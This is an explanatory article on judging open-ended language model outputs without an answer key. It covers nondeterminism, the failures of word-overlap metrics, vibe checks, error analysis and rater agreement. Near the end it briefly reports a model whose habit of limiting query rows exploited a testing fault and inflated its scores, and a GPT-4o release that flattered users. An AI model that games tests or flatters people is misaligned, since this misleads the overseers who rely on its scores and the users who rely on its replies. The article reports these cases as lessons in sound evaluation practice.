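# Evaluating open-ended language model outputs without a ground truth: manual inspection and automated metrics

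## What counts as a good answer when there is no single correct one?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Many companies build products on these models, for instance to draft replies to customers or comment on pupils' essays. Evaluation means finding out whether the model's text is good enough.

Judging an output is easy when there is an answer key. If a model reads invoices and returns the total due, a script can compare each total with the figure in the accounts. That figure is the *ground truth*, a label or answer that people accept as correct and can score an output against. A reply to a customer whose kettle arrived broken has no such key. It can open with an apology or the offer of a replacement, run to two lines or ten, and still be acceptable. *Open-ended output* is text for which many different answers would be acceptable.

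The difficulty is greatest in *custom tasks*, which developers define for a model through prompts, data and surrounding code, and which no public benchmark (a shared test for comparing models) covers. For *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people who write prompts for applications. All eight had defined a custom task and judged the outputs by qualities specific to their application, which no existing metric measured. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who worked on products as different as a system that writes up clinical conversations and a platform that generates maths stories for individual children.

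A *reference answer* is one example of a good output, such as a reply that an experienced customer service agent once sent, though other answers may be just as good. A *criterion* is a stated property that an output must have to count as acceptable, such as "gives the correct deadline for returns". Van der Maden and colleagues instead use "criterion" for the pass mark, such as a score above 0.95. A *metric* is any rule that turns outputs into a number, such as calculating the share of replies that meet a criterion. A *test set* is a fixed collection of inputs on which developers run each version of their product. A *regression* is a loss of quality, overall or on some inputs, caused by a change to the prompt, model or surrounding code. For example, if a new prompt improves replies about late parcels but worsens replies about broken kettles, it has caused a regression on kettles, even if the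 average score stays the same.

Open-ended requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort short English queries from a log of real chatbot conversations. The model classed 26,070 as open-ended, meaning they had many plausible answers and no single ground truth, and 8,817 as closed. This ratio of roughly three to one is only a rough guide, because a model did the sorting and chat queries are not custom tasks.

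### Three situations without ground truth

People say "there is no ground truth" of situations that have little in common.

Sometimes many answers are acceptable, but a competent reader can still judge whether any given answer is one of them. The kettle reply is mostly like this. The developer cannot write a complete list of right answers to match outputs against. Kim and colleagues make the same point about open-ended generation in general, where very different outputs can be equally valid and there are too many valid outputs for any set of references to cover.

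On some tasks, competent people disagree about quality. One experienced service manager may find a reply warm while another finds it grovelling. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is "correct", because the item or the criterion is ambiguous or because the raters differ on principle. Their examples are "helpfulness", where people may reasonably differ over length, and "toxicity", which depends on cultural context. A majority vote still produces a label in these cases, but the label depends on who was on the panel.

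It is unclear how much of this disagreement a developer can remove. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and treats ambiguity as a flaw to fix. This is good advice when the instructions are vague, but if Guerdan and colleagues are right, some disagreement would remain however the instructions were worded.

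Other tasks have a correct verdict, but only a costly expert can give it. A generated clinical note either preserves what the doctor and patient meant or it does not. Van der Maden and colleagues mention errors that could reverse a diagnosis, and a layperson may well miss them. Anthropic calls human graders the gold standard but notes that they are expensive and slow, and that the work often requires many experts. Cheaper raters are a poor substitute. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers have judged machine-written text, Reiter (2026) observes that rating scales work less well on the subtle faults of today's fluent output, especially with crowdworkers, some of whom let a chatbot do the rating. More studies now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems in the text.

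These situations need different remedies, so it helps to keep them apart. More expert review will settle whether the clinical note is accurate, but not whether a reply is too apologetic. For the reply, the most accurate result may be a split, such as "six of ten managers would send this." A single complaint reply can raise all three difficulties, because it can be worded in many ways, its tone is a matter of taste, and it may take a lawyer to determine whether the customer has a legal right to a refund.

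### The same prompt, a different output

Given the same prompt and the same complaint twice, a model may also produce two different replies. This complicates evaluation even when a task has an answer key.

Replies to the same prompt vary mostly by design. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. Nicholson's *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small study of two older models, repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

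Output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Nicholson found that the number of distinct answers at that setting was about 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a model run on the author's own hardware. This count treats any change in wording as a new answer, so it doesn't measure changes in quality.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces why a model can give different outputs for the same request. The company's engineers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

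A server processes requests in batches, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. Once the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the processors can also alter a model's responses.

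*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) divides variation in a model's outputs into intentional variation, from sampling, and unintentional variation, from the system that runs the model. A developer who uses a model through an API has limited control over sampling and almost none over that system. For example, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the sampling temperature.

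Evaluation is still possible because averages can be steadier than single outputs. The same paper describes three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

A single reply is weak evidence of how well a system handles an input. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and calculates that a system that succeeds on 75% of its trials at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The same complaint can therefore get a good reply one day and a bad one the next even if the product hasn't changed.

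Researchers disagree about how much the substance of responses varies along with the wording. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models and found, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, that a model's responses to the same query were usually very similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much similarity is too much. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse.

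### Why counting shared words fails

The oldest automatic method for evaluating outputs without an answer key is to write one reference answer per input and measure how closely each output resembles it. Reiter recounts that by 2010, BLEU had effectively become the standard score of this kind for machine translation, and ROUGE for summaries. Both count shared *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU measures the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference (precision). It calculates this share separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) classifies ROUGE as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output.

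A reference reply might be "We will refund your order within five days." One output, "Expect your money back in five days or less," is a fair paraphrase. Another, "We will not refund your order within five days," copies the reference but adds "not".

| Measure | Good paraphrase | Wrong near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Two-word runs found in the reference | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
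| Three-word runs found in the reference | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Four-word runs found in the reference | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE recall, single words | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The reply that tells the customer the opposite of the truth scores higher on every line. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, and some variants avoid the flat zero, but neither changes which of these two replies ranks higher. The scores depend on which words appear, so "not", as one word among nine, has little effect on them.

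In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (natural language generation), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested how closely automatic metrics match human judgments. They collected 2,460 outputs from three systems that turned structured facts about hotels and restaurants into sentences. Three crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The researchers then correlated these scores with 21 automatic metrics, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. No metric reached a moderate correlation, and the best result for a word-based metric was 0.30.

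One case in their data resembles the refund example. The reference was "the donatello has internet", and a system wrote that there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello. People rated this sentence 6, but its word-overlap scores, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4. A garbled sentence about a riverside restaurant scored 2.4, though people rated it 1.

The study's results are less damning than its overall correlation suggests. The metrics agreed moderately with people on outputs that people found uninformative, but failed to distinguish middling outputs from good ones. Low ratings made up no more than 7% of the data, so the overall correlation was bound to look poor. The human raters also agreed only moderately with one another. The study judged the metrics reasonably reliable for comparing whole systems rather than single sentences. However, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art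 of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a later and larger comparison of systems on restaurant descriptions, found correlations with human judgements below 0.2 throughout.

Adding more reference answers may not make automated metrics more reliable. Novikova and colleagues found that metrics did best on the dataset with only two references per input and worse on the two datasets with more than five. They suspect that with many references, nearly any output will match one.

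These systems predate large language models, and the case against word overlap has since grown stronger. Reiter notes that current models can sometimes write as well as people or better. When they do, similarity to a human-written reference is a strange standard for judging their output.

Researchers have partly moved to scoring without a reference answer. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 research papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share that used an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Researchers still use BLEU and ROUGE alongside the newer methods, partly because old datasets come with a single reference answer and overlap is quick to compute. A product team with a custom task, by contrast, often has no reference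 answers.

### A team with two prompts

Suppose a team uses a prompt to draft replies to customer complaints. The current prompt, version A, gives an acceptable reply on 80% of inputs, where "acceptable" means that a careful colleague who knows the company's rules would send it. Someone rewrites the prompt, and the new version, B, gives an acceptable reply on 70%. The change is a regression because it raises the share of unacceptable replies from 20% to 30%.

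Nobody on the team knows either figure. Team members read the replies to a set of 40 inputs themselves. They can also run both versions on a log of 2,000 past complaints, though the log contains no verdicts, and they have time to label 200 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. They must use these resources to decide whether to release version B.

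## Why do developers start by reading outputs themselves?

The team that rewrote its complaint prompt can form a first opinion of version B within minutes by running it on a few complaints and reading the replies. In *manual inspection*, a person reads outputs and judges them, with or without written criteria. Practitioners call it a *vibe check* when there are no written criteria and no fixed sample.

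Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 12 of them described vibe checks. One called them "irreplaceable". Most struggled to explain what they did beyond following a gut feeling, and only three gave a fairly clear account. A designer who worked on a creative writing assistant had the most elaborate method. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line would sound like that character if spoken aloud, and entered scores out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. She still described the result as "based on vibes", which seems accurate because the scores recorded her impressions.

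A vibe check can also help developers prepare a more formal evaluation. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement first tried some prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated many more responses with different prompts and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

Few of the interviewees relied on reading alone. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts, and 13 had attempted automated tests. Only three used an LLM judge, for example to check whether a chatbot's answers kept to the documents it had retrieved. These counts include only people who brought up a practice in a conversation of 45 to 60 minutes, so they are not rates for the industry. Someone who never mentioned vibe checks may do them every day.

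### How common it is

Larger surveys also find that most developers have people check outputs, though each survey asked something different. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, of which 182 went on to the questions about language models. 76.6% of respondents reported spending manual effort on testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, but it is a share of respondents, and the survey did not measure how much time they spent.

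Developers were already reading outputs themselves before ChatGPT. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who built or studied text-generating systems and surveyed 61, mostly researchers. One interviewee chose between systems by "reading a lot of samples" and picking the one that seemed better overall. Of the survey respondents who examined outputs by hand, only 38% always or often followed a formal method. Even so, 71% of all respondents considered practitioners' own inspection a reliable way to evaluate a system, compared with 50% for automatic metrics.

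Two more recent surveys cover products in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps. Its question about evaluation methods received only 31 responses, and respondents could choose more than one method. The other survey comes from Vercel's *What is LLM evaluation?*, which argues for automated testing and promotes the company's own tools for it.

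| Survey | Respondents | Checking by people | Automated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2022 | 61 practitioners, mostly researchers | 77% always or often read outputs | 85% always or often use automatic metrics |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024 | Microsoft staff | 76.6% report manual effort | 50.6% have tried LLM judges |
| Vercel, late 2024 to early 2025 | 656 developers | 70% test manually | 34% run automated evaluations |
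| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 31 people with agents in use | 74% have people check outputs | 52% use LLM judges |

The four figures for checking by people measure different things, although they are close together. Pan and colleagues, for instance, include experts and end users who approve an agent's work while it is running, as well as developers who read outputs during development. Their abstract describes 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question allowed several answers, so it can't show which method came first.

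The surveys show that developers use reading and automated scoring together. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 39% of respondents combined an LLM judge with human checks. Among the 20 teams they interviewed in depth, every team with a judge also had people review outputs. At some of these teams, the judge rated its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence ones, and the team checked a random sample of the rest.

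Fully automated evaluation is rare, at least among young companies. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies connected with a startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and three (11%) had a structured test set with automated scoring.

### A working prompt comes before a test set

Developers read outputs themselves partly because labelling test examples takes work. Older machine learning methods learned from labelled examples, so a developer who wanted to sort complaints had to collect labelled complaints before anything worked. If training took 10,000 of them, another 1,000 for testing added only a tenth to the labelling effort.

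A language model can draft replies to complaints without labelled examples. The developer writes a prompt in minutes and may have a usable product within hours. Labelling 1,000 test cases would take far longer than all the other work, so the developer tries the prompt on three complaints and adjusts it until all three replies read well.

The test set then grows one hard case at a time. For example, a colleague tries the system on a complaint about both a broken kettle and a late parcel, and the reply ignores the parcel. The developer adds this complaint to the set, changes the prompt, and rereads all four replies, because a change that fixes the new case may break an old one. After ten or twenty additions, rereading everything becomes tedious, and automated scoring starts to seem worth setting up.

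Anthropic similarly recommends in its guide that teams start from the checks they already make by hand and the failures that users report. It considers 20 to 50 simple test cases a good beginning, because changes to a young product tend to have large effects that show up even in a small set. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in fields as different as human resources and infrastructure maintenance, where teams wrote some questions with good answers, collected real interactions, and had experts help extend the set. Starting with a full test set can take months of collecting and labelling data, as it did for two of their case-study teams.

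A set that grows this way is a good record of past failures, but it over-represents complaints that once caused trouble. The share of good replies on it may therefore be well above or below the share that customers receive.

### Why scores disappoint product teams

Cost explains why developers start by reading outputs, but not why they keep reading them after trying metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues give four explanations, attributing all of them to the technology or its rapid spread rather than to practitioners' inexperience.

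Providers train language models for broad ability, and a team that rents access to one can usually change only the prompt and the surrounding code. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore little guarantee that the model will do a product's specific task well, such as writing replies about kettles. One interviewee said such benchmarks were "bordering on useless" for his product.

Outputs vary between runs, and there is no ground truth to compare them with. Developers have to invent test inputs and agree on what success means, and they may have to do so again for the next project.

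Developers have no standard fix when a familiar metric such as "helpfulness" falls for a language model. In older machine learning systems, an alarm might show that incoming data had changed, and engineers knew to retrain the model on newer data.

Evaluation platforms have multiplied so fast that learning one can take more effort than it seems worth. Teams improvise with spreadsheets instead, which become hard to maintain as the product grows.

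The lack of a single right answer is probably the most important of the four explanations. The practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' study, who were reading outputs in 2022, faced it too. Several of them spoke of building or training their own models, so renting a general-purpose model can't explain their habit. The effort of learning new platforms looks more like a temporary problem, which one good, simple tool could solve.

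Nahar and colleagues found that nine of the twelve Microsoft product teams they studied made at least some use of LLM judges. Only three of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees did, even though the Microsoft study is older. Microsoft had built its own frameworks for such judges, so resources seem to affect how much a team automates. Reading was still necessary, though. Some of the Microsoft interviewees called the judges "flaky", and teams had people review the judges' verdicts.

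Privacy rules barred some Microsoft developers from reading any customer conversations. A few teams had a language model rate the conversations and saw only the ratings. About a quarter of the survey's respondents had tried something similar.

### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*. One interviewee asked what anyone should do with a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing what had caused it. Another worked on a product that was scored for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers kept to the source documents. She asked her colleagues what they would do if the score were 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product, but nobody would answer.

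A product built on a language model has many parts that affect one another. Suppose a reply promises a refund after the deadline has passed. The prompt may never have mentioned deadlines. The *retrieval* step, which searches the company's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, may have fetched last year's policy. Or the model may have failed to follow the right policy even though it was in the prompt. A low score would be the same in all three cases, but a developer who reads the reply next to the retrieved passages can often tell them apart.

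Reading outputs doesn't always show developers what is wrong or how to fix it. One team tested a chatbot with a range of people, and a young Black woman found it patronising, which the developers hadn't noticed. They accepted her comment but had to guess whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. One interviewee's team sometimes found it easier to start again than to work out what was wrong.

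Van der Maden and colleagues suggest changing one thing at a time and recording the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change. They also advise asking experts to explain why an output fails instead of only marking it wrong. Both suggestions come from patterns in the interviews, and nobody has tested whether teams that follow them improve their products faster.

### What people test when they test by feel

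If practitioners can't explain their own vibe checks, looking at many of them together may help. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about comparing general-purpose models, which differs slightly from judging one's own product. Of the volunteers, 82% said they had "vibe-tested" a model, and 86% had used one that felt very different from what they expected from its benchmark scores. When judging outputs, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the output suited their way of working.

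The researchers also gathered 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They used language models to help identify each test and the qualities the reviewer mentioned, and checked the results by hand. They concluded that people personalize both the input to a vibe test and the criteria for judging the output. For the input, people choose the kind of task, its difficulty, the background they supply and how much they leave vague. For the output, they choose which qualities to judge, such as clarity, tone, mental effort or trustworthiness.

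The researchers then tested whether these choices affect which model wins. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary users, from a beginner in programming to an advanced developer. They took programming problems from two public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each problem as each user might phrase it. As a control, they also made neutral paraphrases that added nothing about the user. Two models answered each version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the answers from that user's point of view.

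For the beginner, the judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems from one benchmark and 77% on the rewritten problems. It was 6% with the neutral paraphrases, so rewording alone did not cause the increase. For the advanced developer, the preference for GPT-5.1 fell from 91% on the original problems to 58% on the rewritten ones.

The researchers' own reading of the answers suggests why. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained its solution at length, like a tutor. The longer explanations suited a beginner better when the prompt was a bare benchmark problem, but GPT-5.1 did much better once the problem itself reflected a beginner's needs.

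The size of these shifts is uncertain because the judges were language models. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons and mostly agreed with the judges on the original problems. Only eight of the 32 used rewritten problems, and agreement on those was too low to be conclusive. The main result therefore depends on the judgments with the least human support. The experiment also covered only short programming tasks and included no human vibe tests, so it can't show whether people who judge by feel judge well.

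The finding supports testing a product on real customer complaints rather than relying on a public benchmark. But a developer's vibe check also reflects their own writing style and preferences. A developer who types neat, polite complaints and likes short replies may choose a prompt that works badly for angry, rambling customers.

### A stage to outgrow or a permanent need?

People who build these products disagree about whether reading should give way to automated scoring as a product matures.

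According to Anthropic, teams get "surprisingly far" with manual testing and intuition, until the product is in wide use and customers complain that it has got worse. The team then can't tell a real regression from chance, or try a fix on hundreds of inputs before releasing it. For its own programming assistant, Claude Code, Anthropic started with feedback from employees and outside users. It added automated tests later, first for narrow issues such as brevity and then for harder ones such as needlessly complicated code.

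The machine learning teacher Andrew Ng made a similar complaint in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch. He wrote that many projects rely on people to judge outputs for too long and add automated evaluation too late. He recommended starting with a few rough automated tests and improving them.

Vercel is harsher about manual review, saying it covers only the cases a person remembers to try. It gives the plausible example of a team that changed one word of a prompt, checked the results by hand, and discovered a week later that the change had broken a whole class of outputs. But Vercel goes too far when it adds that a reviewer who approves ten good outputs has learned nothing about the eleventh. If only 70% of outputs were acceptable, ten chosen at random would all be acceptable only about 3% of the time, so ten good outputs are at least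 weak evidence that the next will be good.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue instead that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, because people notice qualities that no metric covers. They also argue that researchers should help teams do these checks more systematically. Pan and colleagues likewise expect that human checking could remain a deliberate part of how agents work. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison writes that Hamel Husain, who teaches a paid course on evaluation with Shreya Shankar, reports spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. That figure combines error analysis, which means reading outputs and sorting their faults, with other evaluation work.

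Part of the disagreement comes from a misreading. Van der Maden and colleagues say that Zhou and colleagues see manual methods as part of an "in-between phase" before better metrics arrive. The phrase comes from one of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees, who was describing how everyone used whichever automatic metrics they could find. Nahar and colleagues, who list manual testing as a problem and call it labour-intensive and inefficient, better represent the view that van der Maden and colleagues oppose.

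The interviews are weak evidence that developers will always need to read outputs themselves. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on what people said they did, without watching them work. People may well defend a habit they already have. Not all the interviewees regarded vibe checks as good enough, either. Eleven described trying to turn their improvised methods into something reusable, and one called the current state of his work "not at all scientific". The steady survey figures are also inconclusive, because they could reflect either a permanent need or a stage that each new team has to go through.

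Most of the teams in the sources that already have automated scoring still read outputs themselves, which suggests that reading is more than a stage before automation. The teams with LLM judges in Pan and colleagues' case studies kept their human reviewers. Descript, a video-editing company that Anthropic describes, moved from manual grading to LLM judges but still has people check the judges from time to time.

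Reading outputs can reveal faults in the test itself. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post from Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes a case from Anthropic. An engineer named Buleandra had test results in which a newer model appeared to do much better than an older one. Before sharing them, he read the records of what the models had done and found that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the testing software. After he fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

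The evidence favours reading outputs to find faults and using metrics to compare versions. Ng and Anthropic are right that a person reading by feel can't compare two versions across hundreds of inputs, so the complaint team will need more than reading to find out whether B is worse than A. But nobody can write a criterion for a fault, such as version B offering refunds to customers who asked for repairs, until someone has noticed it. Reading also changes the reader's standards, an effect called criteria drift. A model can score well despite a fault that people sense, as when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 although some testers had felt that something was off.

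Better LLM judges may take over some of this noticing too. None of these studies compared teams that kept reading outputs with similar teams that stopped, so they don't show how much reading still adds once good automated scores exist.

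## How do readers' impressions become criteria, and how consistent are they?

Someone on the complaint team reads a reply from version B and finds it slightly off. This impression may be right, but a colleague can't apply it to the next reply, and the same person may apply it differently tomorrow. The team has to turn such impressions into criteria before comparing two prompts.

The usual method is *error analysis*, in which a person reads a sample of outputs, notes what is wrong with each one, sorts the notes into types of failure and counts them. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They offer this as practical advice and cite no experiments for their numbers.

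### From notes to criteria

The work starts with a sample of real inputs and outputs that covers different kinds of users and requests. A person who knows the field, here a senior customer service agent, reads each complaint with its reply and writes a note in her own words. Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first thing that goes wrong in each record, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. The agent groups her notes only after writing them. These are ten invented replies from version B, with her notes and the types she settles on.

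| Complaint | Note on the reply | Failure type |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle arrived broken, wants a refund | Fine. One apology, clear date for the refund. | None |
| Kettle leaks, wants a repair | Offers a refund. She asked for a repair! | Wrong remedy |
| Parcel a week late | Apologises four times before saying where the parcel is. | Tone |
| Toaster failed after 14 months, wants a refund | Promises a refund, but our deadline passed long ago. | Broken rule |
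| Kettle broken and parcel late | Nothing about the parcel. | Missed request |
| Mug in the wrong colour | Fine. | None |
| Lamp flickers, wants a repair | Refund again. He says he wants to keep the lamp. | Wrong remedy |
| Present arrived after the birthday | Ends "Have a fantastic day!" Jarring? | Tone |
| Charged twice | Fine, a bit long. | None |
| Two cups missing, asks about a discount | Sorts out the cups, ignores the discount. | Missed request |

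She counts two wrong remedies, two missed requests, two lapses of tone and one broken rule. The grouping is partly a matter of judgement. She could have merged the wrong remedies and missed requests into "doesn't do what the customer asked", which would then be the most common fault. She keeps them apart because they probably need different fixes. The wrong remedies may come from a prompt that overemphasises refunds, whereas the missed requests suggest that the model deals with one point and stops.

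She then writes pass-or-fail criteria for the faults that are frequent or serious:

- The reply offers the remedy the customer asked for, if the company's rules allow it.
- The reply responds to every request in the complaint.
- The reply promises nothing that the company's rules forbid.

The developer keeps the last criterion, though it comes from a single reply, because every unauthorised refund costs money. She leaves tone for later because she isn't sure that a colleague would object to the same phrases. When a reply fails one of these criteria, she knows where to look. The counts help her decide what to fix first, but they don't estimate how often customers meet each fault, because she chose the ten replies for variety and ten are too few to reveal rare faults.

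Husain and Shankar recommend reading until "theoretical saturation", a term from qualitative research for the point where new records neither reveal new types of failure nor change the existing ones. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they advise annotating at least 30 records unaided and reviewing at least 100 in all. After the first 30, an AI agent can search the rest for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. They keep the agent out of the first pass because its guesses could bias the reader, who might then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would notice. Because the later search looks for known types of failure, it will mostly find those, and the reader may seem to reach saturation too early. Adding some randomly chosen records would reduce that risk.

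### Criteria change as people read

In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says that writing a rubric (a list of criteria with scoring instructions) before looking at any data is a common mistake. An earlier study led by Shankar, who co-wrote the guidance above, suggests why.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check that best matches those marks and reports how close the match is.

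Nine practitioners who had put language models into products tried EvalGen in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, which was to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Seven started from criteria, and two chose to grade some outputs first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but relaxed this to "most" after seeing the outputs. Another noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave only "Nike", and had to rethink the rule about hashtags. One participant gave outputs bad marks only to stay consistent with earlier marks. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading, and Shankar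 and colleagues call the resulting change in criteria *criteria drift*.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on final criteria with more time, because people adapted their criteria to this model's outputs, and a new prompt or model will produce different ones. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but one short session on an unfamiliar task isn't enough to settle it. A team that has handled complaints for years would probably start with firmer criteria than someone seeing the tweets for the first time.

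A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), partly supports that expectation. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people used only the prompt to write criteria for AI advice on nutrition or algebra, then revised the criteria after reading three outputs. Before seeing any output, the experts wrote precise criteria, such as limits on added sugar in a breakfast cereal. After reading the outputs, they focused more on presentation. For example, the dietitians went from no criteria about understandable wording to an average of 4.2 each.

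People added some of the later criteria in response to errors. One dietitian, for example, ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it. They added others to endorse something the outputs already did, such as putting a bulleted list under each recommendation. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether drift is partly overfitting, meaning that people adjust their criteria to fit the outputs they happen to see. The relaxed rule about proper nouns may be an example. Neither study checked whether the later criteria served users better, so nobody knows how often drift reflects learning rather than lower standards.

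Husain's warning therefore seems too strong for rules that don't depend on the outputs. The complaint team can write down its refund deadline before reading any outputs, as long as it treats its list of criteria as unfinished.

Comparisons can mislead when they mix grades from different stages. Suppose the reader grades version A's replies on Monday and version B's on Tuesday, when she starts failing replies that miss a request. B will look worse even if both versions miss equally many. She should settle the criteria first and then regrade everything, including the earliest replies. Some tools now help with this. Husain describes one that updates the list of failure types as a person annotates and checks earlier records for each new pattern. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, which also derives criteria from outputs by looking for what separates those with different scores.

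### How far readers agree

Even with settled criteria, a reader may judge the same reply differently on another day, and a colleague may judge it differently on the same day. The plain percentage of matching verdicts makes readers look more consistent than they are. If two readers each accept 80% of replies at random, they will agree on 68% of them by luck (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

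kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers agree on 84% of replies, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers also use related measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, that estimate chance agreement differently, so small differences between figures from different studies mean little.

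Professionals are fairly consistent with themselves about overall quality, but less so about specific errors. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) reports on two professional audio describers, who write spoken descriptions of films for blind audiences. One rated descriptions and tagged errors in Italian, and the other did the same in German. On descriptions that they rated twice, their quality ratings reached kappas of 0.72 and 0.80. Their error tags were much less stable, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical text but only 0.04 for a "contextual gap". A reader can therefore judge consistently that a text is poor without consistently identifying why, which is a problem for error analysis because its counts depend on the reasons identified.

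Readers can also be consistent individually and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair much later in reverse order, nobody's rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37. The raters seem to have applied stable but different standards.

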